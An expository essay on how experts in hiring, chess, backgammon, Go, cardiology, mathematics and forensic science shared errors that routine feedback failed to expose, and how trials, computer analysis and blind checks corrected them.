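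Some people erred the other way. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, AI improves even faster than it actually did. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, first estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over to new questions of a familiar kind, but much less reliably to an unfamiliar subject. The superforecasters stayed ahead from one tournament year to the next, and Budescu and Chen's weights, derived from past events, improved forecasts of later ones. Larrick and Feiler report that experts in general transfer little skill from one field to another. The habit of giving honest probabilities may carry over to a new subject, but a forecaster still has to learn how fast a particular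 technology tends to improve.

The second mistake Todd identifies in the early forecasts was treating a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had seen enough results to correct both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

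## Shared errors that survived feedback

Todd could correct his forecasts because the results measured what he had predicted. Experts in other fields may get results every day that never test a belief they all share. A manager learns how the people she hired are doing, and a chess player learns who won, but both may see similar results whether the belief behind their choices is true or false.

### Decisions that hide their own mistakes

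The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth explained in 1978 that if managers never see how rejected applicants would have done, they can stay confident in judgements that have little validity.

Suppose two firms each interview 1,000 applicants and hire 200. Firm A's interviews are worthless, but it trains its recruits so well that 80% succeed, no matter whom it hires. Firm B offers no training, and only 60% of its applicants would succeed, but its interviewers can pick out the better ones.

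| | Hired people who succeed | Rejected people who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A: worthless interviews, good training | 160 of 200 | 640 of 800 |
| Firm B: useful interviews, no training | 160 of 200 | 440 of 800 |

Managers at each firm see 160 successes and 40 failures, so they will probably feel equally sure of their interviews. Only the last column, which neither firm ever sees, shows that Firm A would have done as well by choosing at random. A second interviewer at Firm A who looks for the same qualities will agree with the first and see the same 80% success rate.

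A 1979 change in Texas law made it possible to see how some rejected medical school applicants would perform. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes how the legislature forced a school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants. The school had already interviewed these people and rejected them, largely because of the impressions they made. They did as well as their classmates in academic and clinical work, and were no more likely to drop out. The interviews had not separated better students from worse ones among the applicants the school met. Because all of these applicants had been good enough to get an interview, the case provides no evidence about those the school rejected earlier.

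Dana and colleagues also tested why people believe in unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. Students predicted other students' grades from good background information, such as earlier grades, and sometimes also from an interview. Some interviewees used a random system to choose their answers. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently from random answers as from real ones, and predicted less accurately for the students they had interviewed than for those they hadn't. In another study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

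Highhouse (2008) reports a survey in which 206 human resources professionals agreed, by more than 3 to 1, that they could learn more from an informal discussion with a candidate. By a similar margin, they also called tests effective. Dakin and Armstrong (1989), in *Predicting job performance*, surveyed personnel consultants in New Zealand, who claimed to use the selection methods they thought most valid. Their beliefs about validity were unrelated to the research findings.

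Sometimes a decision produces the result that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. A colleague who learned his method would have agreed with him and had an equally impressive record.

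Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe such cases as a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. They call an environment "kind" if the information in the two settings matches closely and "wicked" if it doesn't. (Elsewhere, "wicked" refers to cases that most people get wrong.) The manager learns from the people she hired but applies the lesson to everyone who applies. One remedy is to change what people learn from, for instance by hiring a few applicants at random, though few firms would want to pay for it.

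Einhorn and Hogarth argued in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) that a bad way of judging can persist if learning itself is seriously deficient. A method's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works, although people often assume that users of a bad method would have learned to abandon it.

### A chess ending that experts thought was drawn

Board games give players clear feedback, since every game ends with a result nobody can hide, but that result only compares the two players. If both misjudge the same position, the mistake gives neither an advantage.

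In chess, a king and two bishops can generally beat a king and a knight, though the win can take 66 moves. For more than a century, players thought the defender could draw by sheltering near a corner of the board. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman's 1981 book on endings still listed the key position as unresolved but "probably a draw", according to NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*. The bishops win that position in 45 moves by forcing the defender out of the corner and then playing precisely to prevent a second shelter in another corner.

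Computers settled the question by exhaustive calculation. With so few pieces, a program can list every possible position and mark those that are already checkmate. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The resulting table gives the correct result for every position without relying on expert opinion.

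Ordinary games were a poor test of the belief that the position was drawn. A player with the bishops who believed it had little reason to attempt the dozens of exact moves needed to win. Even one who tried might not finish, because the defender can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A win for the bishops didn't refute the belief either. Mikhail Tal won such an ending against Mikhail Botvinnik in their 1961 world championship match, but Botvinnik had missed a chance to reach the shelter, so anyone who still trusted it could attribute the loss to his mistake.

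Human opponents also gave experts little idea of what perfect defence looks like. Everyone correctly believed that a queen beats a rook. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against a computer that defended using a complete table of the ending. He could have won within 31 moves with perfect play, but after 45 he realised that he couldn't win within 50. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from another position, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

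The tables confirmed many of the experts' other verdicts. In 1847 Howard Staunton correctly judged that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, while one bishop and two knights normally only draw. Reuben Fine's standard 1941 textbook was less accurate. It gave the rule that without pawns a player generally needs to be at least a rook ahead to win, but two bishops win against a knight with a smaller advantage than that. A revised edition repeated the rule in 2003.

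### A backgammon opening

In backgammon, players roll dice to race their pieces home around a board. For about thirty years, nearly all experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving one piece to a valuable point where the opponent has a good chance of hitting it. Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* how they came to abandon this. His program, TD-Gammon, which had learned by playing against itself instead of by copying experts, rated slotting below "splitting", in which the player separates two pieces at the far end of the board.

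The comparison used a *rollout*, in which the program takes the position each move would produce and plays it to the end several thousand times with different dice. The best move is the one with the best average result. After Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published the analysis in 1992, a few leading players tried splitting and had some notable tournament successes. By 1995, splitting had almost entirely replaced slotting in tournaments.

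Thirty years of tournaments hadn't shown this because dice add a lot of noise. If one opening wins 51% of games and another 50%, it takes about 20,000 games with each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. When nearly all experts choose the same opening, they never play enough games with the other one to detect the difference.

Tesauro also describes a move that Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made in the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup. Three world-class commentators approved of it, but a different move scored nearly a tenth of a point better in TD-Gammon's rollout, a substantial difference at that level. All four experts had judged the position by the same traditional ideas about which points on the board are valuable, so the commentators' approval added little evidence that the move was right.

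Rollouts have errors of their own, since an imperfect program plays both sides. Tesauro says that TD-Gammon's estimates of a position's value were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more. The program still ranked moves well, because if it overrates one position, it tends to overrate a very similar one by about the same amount, and this shared bias cancels when it compares the two. Tesauro built the program, so his praise for it deserves some caution, but leading players who had no part in building it changed their play.

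He adds that experts had agreed almost unanimously on many beliefs about the game, and by 1995 believed just as strongly that those beliefs were wrong. Someone who measured only agreement would have found it about equally strong in 1985 and 1995, and couldn't have told which beliefs were correct.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within about a year anyone could get programs stronger than any human.

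*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. If the preferred move gave a 52% chance and the actual move 49%, the move scored 97 out of 100. Average scores for the first 60 moves of a game changed little from 1950 to 2016, even though professionals played for a living and saw a clear result after every game, and then rose sharply.

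The estimates behind that finding adjust for each player's general level, so they mostly track whether the same people got better over time. They could miss progress that came from stronger newcomers replacing weaker veterans. The sudden rise after 2016 is easier to interpret, because many of the same professionals were playing before and after it.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. Before the AI programs became public, a typical move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best choice. Afterwards the loss shrank by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. Professionals may not use programs during a match, so they must have learned something they could use unaided.

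How much professional Go players learned from AI is disputed. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a Go player, argues that professionals had mostly memorised the program's usual openings. The essayist reports making only five to ten real decisions in the first 60 moves of a typical game, and considers them less important on average than later ones. Shin and colleagues had already tested this explanation and found that play also improved in moves that differed from the program's, in moves 21 to 50, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. The essayist finds these tests unconvincing. But even if professionals only memorised better openings, they had shared an error, because their old openings were worse than others they could have played.

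The openings are the most direct evidence that professionals shared the error. Professionals use standard sequences of moves in the corners, which they refined over centuries and regarded as fair to both sides. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight moves of these sequences from 2003 to 2021. The previously most popular sequences quickly fell out of use. A sequence that had almost never appeared before 2017 became the most popular, and its share soon reached 18.7%. By the program's estimates, the new sequences were also fairer.

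Individual slips could explain an average loss of 2.47 points much more easily than they could explain why almost no professional played a good sequence. If both players think a sequence is fair when it slightly favours White, some players will lose games because of it as Black and win games because of it as White. These losses and wins nearly even out over a career, so nobody's ranking suffers.

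Agreement increased as play improved. The four most common sequences made up between 8% and 13% of the total for about 15 years before the programs, and their share then rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also found that the chance of two randomly picked corner sequences from the same year being identical rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth.

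The new agreement has a better basis than the old one, but it also has a common source. If the programs misjudge a corner, the professionals who study with them will probably misjudge it too. Tesauro warned in 1995 that a program that learns a game without dice by playing itself may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that seems to work within that range.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues later found a similar error in Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained an opponent specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, and the tactic also worked against other leading programs. KataGo had learned from millions of games with unambiguous results, but its opponent in training had never tried this tactic. The positions are unusual, so the flaw probably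 has little effect on Shin and colleagues' grades for ordinary openings.

### A heart treatment that raised the death rate

Doctors see what happens to their patients, but they can't see what would have happened without the treatment. They may also watch the wrong result. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent extra heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and doctors commonly prescribed them, hoping to prevent sudden death. Heart monitors gave quick, clear feedback by showing the extra beats disappear.

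The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. Doctors used the same test in practice to judge whether the treatment worked. The trial's doctors then randomly assigned the remaining patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results after an average of ten months.

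| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Extra heartbeats were a valid sign of which patients were in danger, but suppressing them didn't eliminate that danger, and the drugs created a new one.

Individual doctors could hardly have noticed that the drugs were causing deaths. Suppose one doctor has 20 patients on the drugs, a colleague has 20 similar patients who take nothing, and they compare deaths after ten months. At the rates in the trial, the first doctor would have no more deaths than the colleague about 38% of the time. These patients were also at risk of dying from their heart disease, so a death caused by the drug looked like one it had failed to prevent. Pooling their impressions would not have helped, because hardly any doctors had an untreated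 group for comparison. The trial randomly assigned patients to such a group.

### Counting reversed treatments

Shared errors that survive feedback are not rare in medicine. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019, *eLife*) searched more than 3,000 randomised trials published in three leading medical journals and identified 396 *medical reversals*, in which a trial found an established practice to be no better than doing less, or than an older or cheaper alternative. Cardiovascular disease accounted for 20% of the reversals, more than any other field, and about a third of the reversals concerned drugs.

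The 396 reversals are about 13% of the 3,000 trials, but this isn't the share of medical practice that is wrong. Many of the trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversals because doctors hadn't yet adopted them. An earlier review, *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), found 1,344 articles about medical practices in ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine, of which 363 tested an established practice. It classed 146 as reversals, which is 11% of all the articles but 40% of those that tested an established practice. Another 138 of the 363 (38%) confirmed the practice.

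The 40% isn't an error rate for all practice either, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. They have more reason to run an expensive trial when they doubt a treatment than when its benefit is obvious, as with setting a broken leg. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. If researchers test 50 of those 100 and only 75 of the 900 that do work, 50 of the 125 tested practices (40%) will fail, although only 10% of all practices don't work.

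A single trial can also be wrong, or its result can apply only to patients like those who took part. A reversal usually means that a practice had no advantage over the alternative, which is a milder failure than doubling the death rate. The review is good evidence that doctors have agreed on hundreds of practices that didn't merit their agreement, but it doesn't show how likely a particular accepted treatment is to work.

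### Unproved conjectures in mathematics

Mathematicians distinguish sharply between a theorem, which has a proof, and a conjecture, which they believe without one. They may agree almost as widely on a famous conjecture as on a theorem, but for different reasons. Anyone with enough training can check a proof step by step. Support for a conjecture comes from cases that fit it, failed attempts to refute it, and its consistency with other beliefs.

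Several long-standing beliefs of this kind were decisively tested in 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2^n possible assignments. Better methods than checking them all had reduced the work, but it still multiplied by a fixed factor with each added variable, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid this.

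In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

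Until then, all the feedback had supported the hypothesis. Every theorist who looked for a much faster method failed, but each failure showed only that one approach didn't work. If they were all trained in the same techniques, their failures were also far from independent. Meanwhile, many papers assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to show that other problems were hard, and those results have now lost that basis. A large body of work that assumes a claim can make the claim look well supported, although hardly any of the work tests it.

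Something similar happened with matrix multiplication, a basic operation on square tables of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n tables takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means a billion steps, compared with a hundred million for an exponent of 2.

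Each faster method lowered the best proven upper bound on the exponent, but none could show where the decline would stop. Researchers who extended the trend down to 2 relied on a long record of results that could only lower their estimate. Only a different kind of result, a proof that no method can do better than 2.25, corrected them.

By contrast, mathematicians were right about the Riemann hypothesis, which they widely believed before it was proved. It describes where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. They believed it partly because computers had checked more than ten trillion of the zeros without finding an exception. A proof was found with AI in November 2026.

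Calculation has misled people about primes. A standard formula overestimates the number of primes below every limit where the true count is known, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it also underestimates the number infinitely often. Mathematicians now expect the first underestimate near a number with 317 digits, far beyond any direct count. The ten trillion zeros checked for the Riemann hypothesis were therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since all of them lie in the range that computers can reach.

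Surveys and published estimates show that experts were less certain than the phrase "widely believed" implies. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and its stronger version 25%. Both were false. He leaned the wrong way on the first, but someone who gives claims a 70% chance of being true should expect about three in ten of them to be false.

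The best surveys are about an open question, whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *The Third P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2019), 88% of respondents thought the answer was no, up from 83% in 2012 and 61% in 2002. The rise looks larger than it is because 22% of respondents in 2002 gave no opinion. Nobody proved anything decisive between the polls, so these figures measure a change in opinion that can't yet be checked against an answer.

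The two wrong beliefs show that talented people can work on a question for decades and still lean toward the same wrong answer. Two wrong beliefs and one right one don't give a success rate for conjectures, because these are among the most famous problems in their fields, and a refutation attracts more attention than a proof of what everyone expected.

### Proofs that experts have checked

Agreement on a published proof is usually much safer, though experts can all miss the same error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. The theorem was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer.

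The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder test, because its proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many mathematicians. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and the theorem lists them all. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, and most mathematicians accepted the result as established. One substantial case still had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with more than a thousand further pages. For two decades, mathematicians mostly agreed on a true theorem whose proof was unfinished. Few could have read the whole proof, so most relied on the word of a few specialists.

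In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote this version in 24 days. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it checks every passage, however eminent the author or familiar the conclusion. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem still held.

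Many of the specialists who wrote and refereed those pages had missed the errors. Their agreement was right about the theorem but less reliable about individual steps, as one would expect if mathematicians check a result partly by using it. A false entry in the list of groups would probably have led to contradictions in later work, but a faulty step towards a true entry would have caused none.

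## Agreement where outcomes seldom come back: fingerprints, fires and autopsies

Randomised trials and computer analysis eventually exposed errors that cardiologists and Go players shared. Forensic experts rarely get such a correction. If a fingerprint examiner attributes a print to the wrong person, the mistake usually goes unnoticed because nobody learns whose print it was. A conviction does not necessarily confirm the match, since the jury may have convicted because it believed the examiner.

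### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators near the scene and sent the FBI images of the fingerprints on it. A computer search of the FBI's files produced a list of people with similar prints, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, concluded that one print was Mayfield's. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match, and Michael Wieners, who headed the unit, reviewed it and agreed.

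In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident", before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, also identified the print as his. About two weeks after the arrest, the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

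Because Daoud's prints were available, investigators could check the examiners' reasoning point by point, which they can rarely do after such an error. The Justice Department's inspector general, in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, puts the unusual resemblance between the two men's fingers first among the causes of the error. Examiners look for places where a ridge ends or splits. Green marked 15 such points that the print seemed to share with Mayfield's finger, and ten of them corresponded at least roughly to features on both men's fingers. Earlier reports had described no more than eight or nine matching points between different people. A resemblance that close can mislead several examiners even if they work independently.

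Searching a huge database makes such coincidences much easier to find. The FBI's files held the prints of more than 47 million people, or about 470 million fingers. Suppose one finger in a billion resembles a given print closely enough to fool an expert. The chance that a particular suspect has such a finger is 1 in 100 million, but the chance that the database contains at least one is more than a third, and the search is designed to find that kind of resemblance. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated certified examiners' errors, had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of them from computer searches.

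Green then made the resemblance look stronger than it was. Before seeing Mayfield's print, he had marked seven features of the print from the bag. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, but comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that he had marked four of those five correctly the first time. Five of the 15 points Green eventually marked matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, because Green used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the blurred one contained.

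The examiners also had to explain away the upper left part of the print, which did not match Mayfield's. Under the profession's own rule, a single unexplained difference rules out an identification. The FBI examiners assumed that this part came from a second touch. Moses independently made much the same assumption because the part did not match Mayfield's print.

### What the other examiners knew

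Everyone who checked Green's work knew his conclusion. Wieners admitted that knowing it biased his review, because he thought highly of Green and Massey. He did not do a complete examination. Massey refused to be interviewed and had left no notes, so it is hard to tell how much Green's conclusion influenced him. Colleagues said he would not have let it affect his judgment. Moses later said that after finding eight matching points, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

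Reluctance to contradict a colleague is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. A panel of seven outside fingerprint experts suggested that disagreement "was not an expected response" at the laboratory, but the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that this had caused the error. Massey did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion, and Moses made the same mistake without working for the FBI. This is good evidence that workplace pressure was not necessary for the error. Knowledge of the first verdict could still have been a cause, because Moses also knew it.

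Still, Wieners had run the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful, but if the verifiers would confirm almost anything, their agreement added as little evidence as that of Goldman's guru-follower. Given the resemblance and the shared knowledge, the four opinions against Mayfield were much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been.

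The Spanish examiners' dissent should have counted for more. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General blames the FBI's failure to take it seriously mainly on the resemblance between the prints and on overconfidence in its own examiners. By April the FBI examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. They knew neither fact when they made the identification, but Wieners conceded that they might have revisited it more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like a washing machine repairman.

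### Where a fire began

Fire investigators try to work out where a fire started and whether somebody set it deliberately. Usually nobody can tell them whether they were right, but instructors can create an answer key by setting a fire themselves.

*Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* (Carman, 2013) describes a 2005 exercise in which federal investigators burned two identical furnished rooms. They let each fire continue for two minutes after *flashover*, when nearly everything exposed in a room ignites. Fifty-three fire investigators then inspected the rooms and named the quarter in which each fire had begun. Three of them (5.7%) were right about the first room, and a different three were right about the second. Random guessing would have given about 13 correct answers per room, and three or fewer only about once in 4,000 attempts, so the damage must have misled the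 investigators.

Carman's explanation is that before flashover a fire burns most fiercely where the fuel is, whereas afterwards fuel gases fill the room and burn where they meet oxygen, often near a door or window. Investigators who took the deepest charring as the starting point were therefore identifying where the air came in. The 5.7% does not measure success in real investigations, because the participants had only a brief look, moved no debris and could not gather other information.

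Tinsley and Gorbett, in *Fire Investigation Origin Determination Survey*, tested a much larger group of about 587 people, mostly experienced investigators. Participants saw photographs and a plan of a burned living room, divided into small numbered squares, and chose where the fire had begun. They then received measurements of how deeply the fire had charred the furniture and altered the plaster walls, and answered again. The fire had started in square 5, under an end table. Square 4, next to it, contained the right side of the sofa.

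| | Photographs only | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Chose grid 4 | 49.9% | 58.4% |
| Chose grid 5, where the fire began | 23.9% | 19.3% |
| Completely certain of the answer | 18.0% | 28.4% |

Based on the full results, the chance that two randomly chosen participants picked the same square rose from about 33% to about 39%. Certainty also increased, while the share choosing the exact origin fell.

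Tinsley and Gorbett nevertheless report that accuracy rose, from 73.8% to 77.7%, because they counted both squares as correct. They reason that an investigator who got as far as the sofa would search the area for something that could have started the fire and eventually reach the end table. That is fair for deciding where to start digging, but less reassuring if an investigator has to say whether the fire began on the sofa or under the table, which could point to different causes.

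They had also chosen the photographs to point to grid 4 and expected the measurements to move people to grid 5. The survey therefore shows how investigators handled one misleading scene, not how often they go wrong. The participants were volunteers, and none of them visited the room. But the result resembles what happened to Green, in that people kept a misleading first impression after seeing more detailed evidence and became surer of it.

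### How false signs of arson spread

Investigators can also share a mistake because they read the same manuals. In *The Mythology of Arson Investigation*, Lentini traces how several supposed signs of arson became accepted knowledge. In 1977 a survey for a US government agency collected the signs investigators used. It warned that these had received "little or no scientific testing" and recommended experiments. Three years later the National Bureau of Standards, a respected government laboratory, published a handbook that repeated most of the signs without the warnings.

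Textbook writers then cited the handbook or one another. A reader who found the same sign in five books might have thought five authorities had confirmed it, when none had tested it. Students learned the signs from experienced investigators, who had learned them the same way.

One of the signs was *crazed* glass, which is covered in fine irregular cracks. Investigators believed that it showed very rapid heating, and so that petrol might have been used. After a large fire in Oakland, California, in 1991, Lentini and his colleagues noticed crazed glass only where firefighters had been at work. In their laboratory experiments, rapid heating never crazed the glass, but rapid cooling did, as when water hits a hot window. The cracks were therefore often caused by the water firefighters used to put out the fire.

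In Britain, the most widely read textbook on the subject correctly attributed the cracks in the glass to cooling, and the false belief never caught on. British and American investigators saw the same kind of glass, so the difference in their beliefs probably came from their books.

Casework did little to correct the American investigators' beliefs. An investigator who testified that crazed glass was a sign of arson might win a conviction, which would seem to support the sign. Lentini adds that someone who has helped send a person to prison on such evidence has a strong reason not to question it. When the National Fire Protection Association published a guide in 1992 that called several of the signs misconceptions, many investigators protested. Years later a Texas fire marshal, asked about a man whom the state had executed for a fatal house fire, said of the old testimony, "They were true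 then, but they aren't now," although only investigators' beliefs about fire had changed.

More recent experiments suggest that burn damage can be informative if investigators read it correctly. *Understanding the Impact of Ventilation on Burn Patterns Can Aid Arson Investigations* (National Institute of Justice, 2020) describes test fires in full-sized houses. Patterns in the room where a fire began led back to its origin once the researchers accounted for open doors and windows. The researchers also report that investigators in past criminal cases had mistaken patterns caused by ventilation for evidence of arson.

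### Autopsies and the story behind an injury

Forensic pathologists, the doctors who investigate suspicious deaths, often know a good deal about a case before they examine the body. They may have heard where the police found it, what witnesses said or whether somebody confessed. People disagree about whether this information improves the pathologists' judgement or biases it.

Oliver (2017), in *The Interpretation of Patterned Injuries in Medicolegal Death Investigation*, set out to study image quality. He began by showing pathologists 68 photographs of what he considered classic injuries, expecting nearly everyone to agree. On average, only 72% gave the most common answer, and the figure for individual questions ranged from 25% to 100%. When he asked the dissenters why, most said that the picture was ambiguous or that they would not commit themselves without a history. Few firmly believed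 in a different diagnosis.

He then ran another survey with 23 similar but not identical photographs, adding a short history and relevant laboratory results. The median share of respondents giving the most common answer rose from 77% on the matching questions in the first survey to 98%, and median confidence rose from 56% to 92%.

Oliver takes this to show that history is essential to diagnosis. A doctor who sees a feverish patient during an Ebola outbreak should ask about recent travel, even though travel is not a physical finding. A bullet wound alone may not show whether a death was murder, suicide or an accident. Oliver cites a study that found the patient's history was the most important part of the diagnosis in 56% of 630 medical cases.

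The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues replied in 2018 that consensus is not accuracy. People who all receive the same story may move towards the same answer whether or not the story is true. The surveys had no answer key, so they could not show whether the extra agreement was on correct diagnoses. The "consensus answer" was a *consensus label*, an answer treated as correct because experts agreed on it.

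Both sides have a point, because they have different uses of the opinion in mind. A pathologist who wants the most probable explanation should use all the relevant evidence, but a court that wants to know what the body shows needs an opinion that does not already include the rest of the case. Suppose the injuries favour murder by 2 to 1, a confession favours it by 9 to 1, and the two are independent. With even odds beforehand, murder is 95% likely. If the pathologist has already counted the confession, but the jury treats the opinion as purely medical and adds the confession again, the jury will put the probability of murder at 99.4%.

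If a hundred pathologists had all read the same confession, their agreement would not make the confession any less likely to be false. A better test would be to give pathologists different histories for the same injury. If they still agreed, their agreement would more likely be due to the injury itself.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure forensic examiners' accuracy by giving them pairs of prints or bullets whose origin is known. Examiners do much better on these tests than the Mayfield case alone would suggest. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that in a large FBI test, examiners were right in 99.8% of identifications and 85% of exclusions (conclusions that a print came from someone else). In the published study, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs. Five made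 a false identification, while 85% of examiners wrongly excluded a true source at least once.

A newer test by Hicklin and colleagues, published in 2025, used prints from searches of the FBI's enlarged database. The 156 examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, and false exclusions in 4.2% of comparisons between prints from the same person. Bigger databases contain more look-alikes, but examiners still seem good at rejecting them. In both tests, however, examiners knew they were being studied and had none of the background information that can accompany a real case.

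Firearms examiners decide whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. In a 2014 study by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases, with the option of answering "inconclusive".

| Answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Different guns | 4 | 1,421 |

The examiners' error rate in comparisons of different guns depends heavily on how one counts the 735 inconclusive answers. Counting them as acceptable gives 22 errors in 2,178 comparisons, or 1.0%. Leaving them out gives 22 in 1,443, or 1.5%, and counting them as errors gives 757 in 2,178, or 35%.

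Those who accept inconclusive answers point out that an examiner who cannot tell should say so. Some laboratories also forbid their staff to rule out a gun from fine marks alone. Critics reply that examiners in a test can protect their scores by answering "inconclusive" whenever a pair looks difficult. They also object that when a suspect's gun did not fire the shot, an inconclusive answer deprives the defence of helpful evidence. In this study, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 34% of the pairs from different guns but only 1% of the pairs from the same gun.

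Calling all 735 inconclusive answers errors goes too far, since none of them implicated anyone. For a jury that has heard a definite match, the most useful comparison is between how often examiners called a match when the pair came from the same gun (98.6%) and when it came from different guns (1.0%). That ratio makes a match strong evidence, and it stays the same however the inconclusive answers are scored. But it would be misleading if examiners were more cautious in the test than at work, because some of the 735 answers might have been false matches in a real case.

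In a larger test published in 2023, Monson and colleagues had 173 firearms examiners make 8,640 comparisons. The examiners made false identifications about 0.7% of the time for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. These figures also do not count inconclusive answers as errors, so they do not resolve the dispute.

### What blind verification changes

In the FBI's fingerprint test, a second participant who independently examined the same pair of prints would have caught every false identification and most false exclusions. A second opinion helps most when errors are individual slips, as most of the false identifications were. At the time of the Mayfield case, the FBI laboratory's procedures wasted much of that benefit.

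Green could choose his own verifier, who would know both the result and whose work it was. If a verifier declined to confirm an identification, a supervisor could ask somebody else without recording the refusal. If each verifier has a 50% chance of rejecting a false match, a laboratory that can ask two verifiers will get a false match confirmed 75% of the time, and the file will show only that two examiners agreed.

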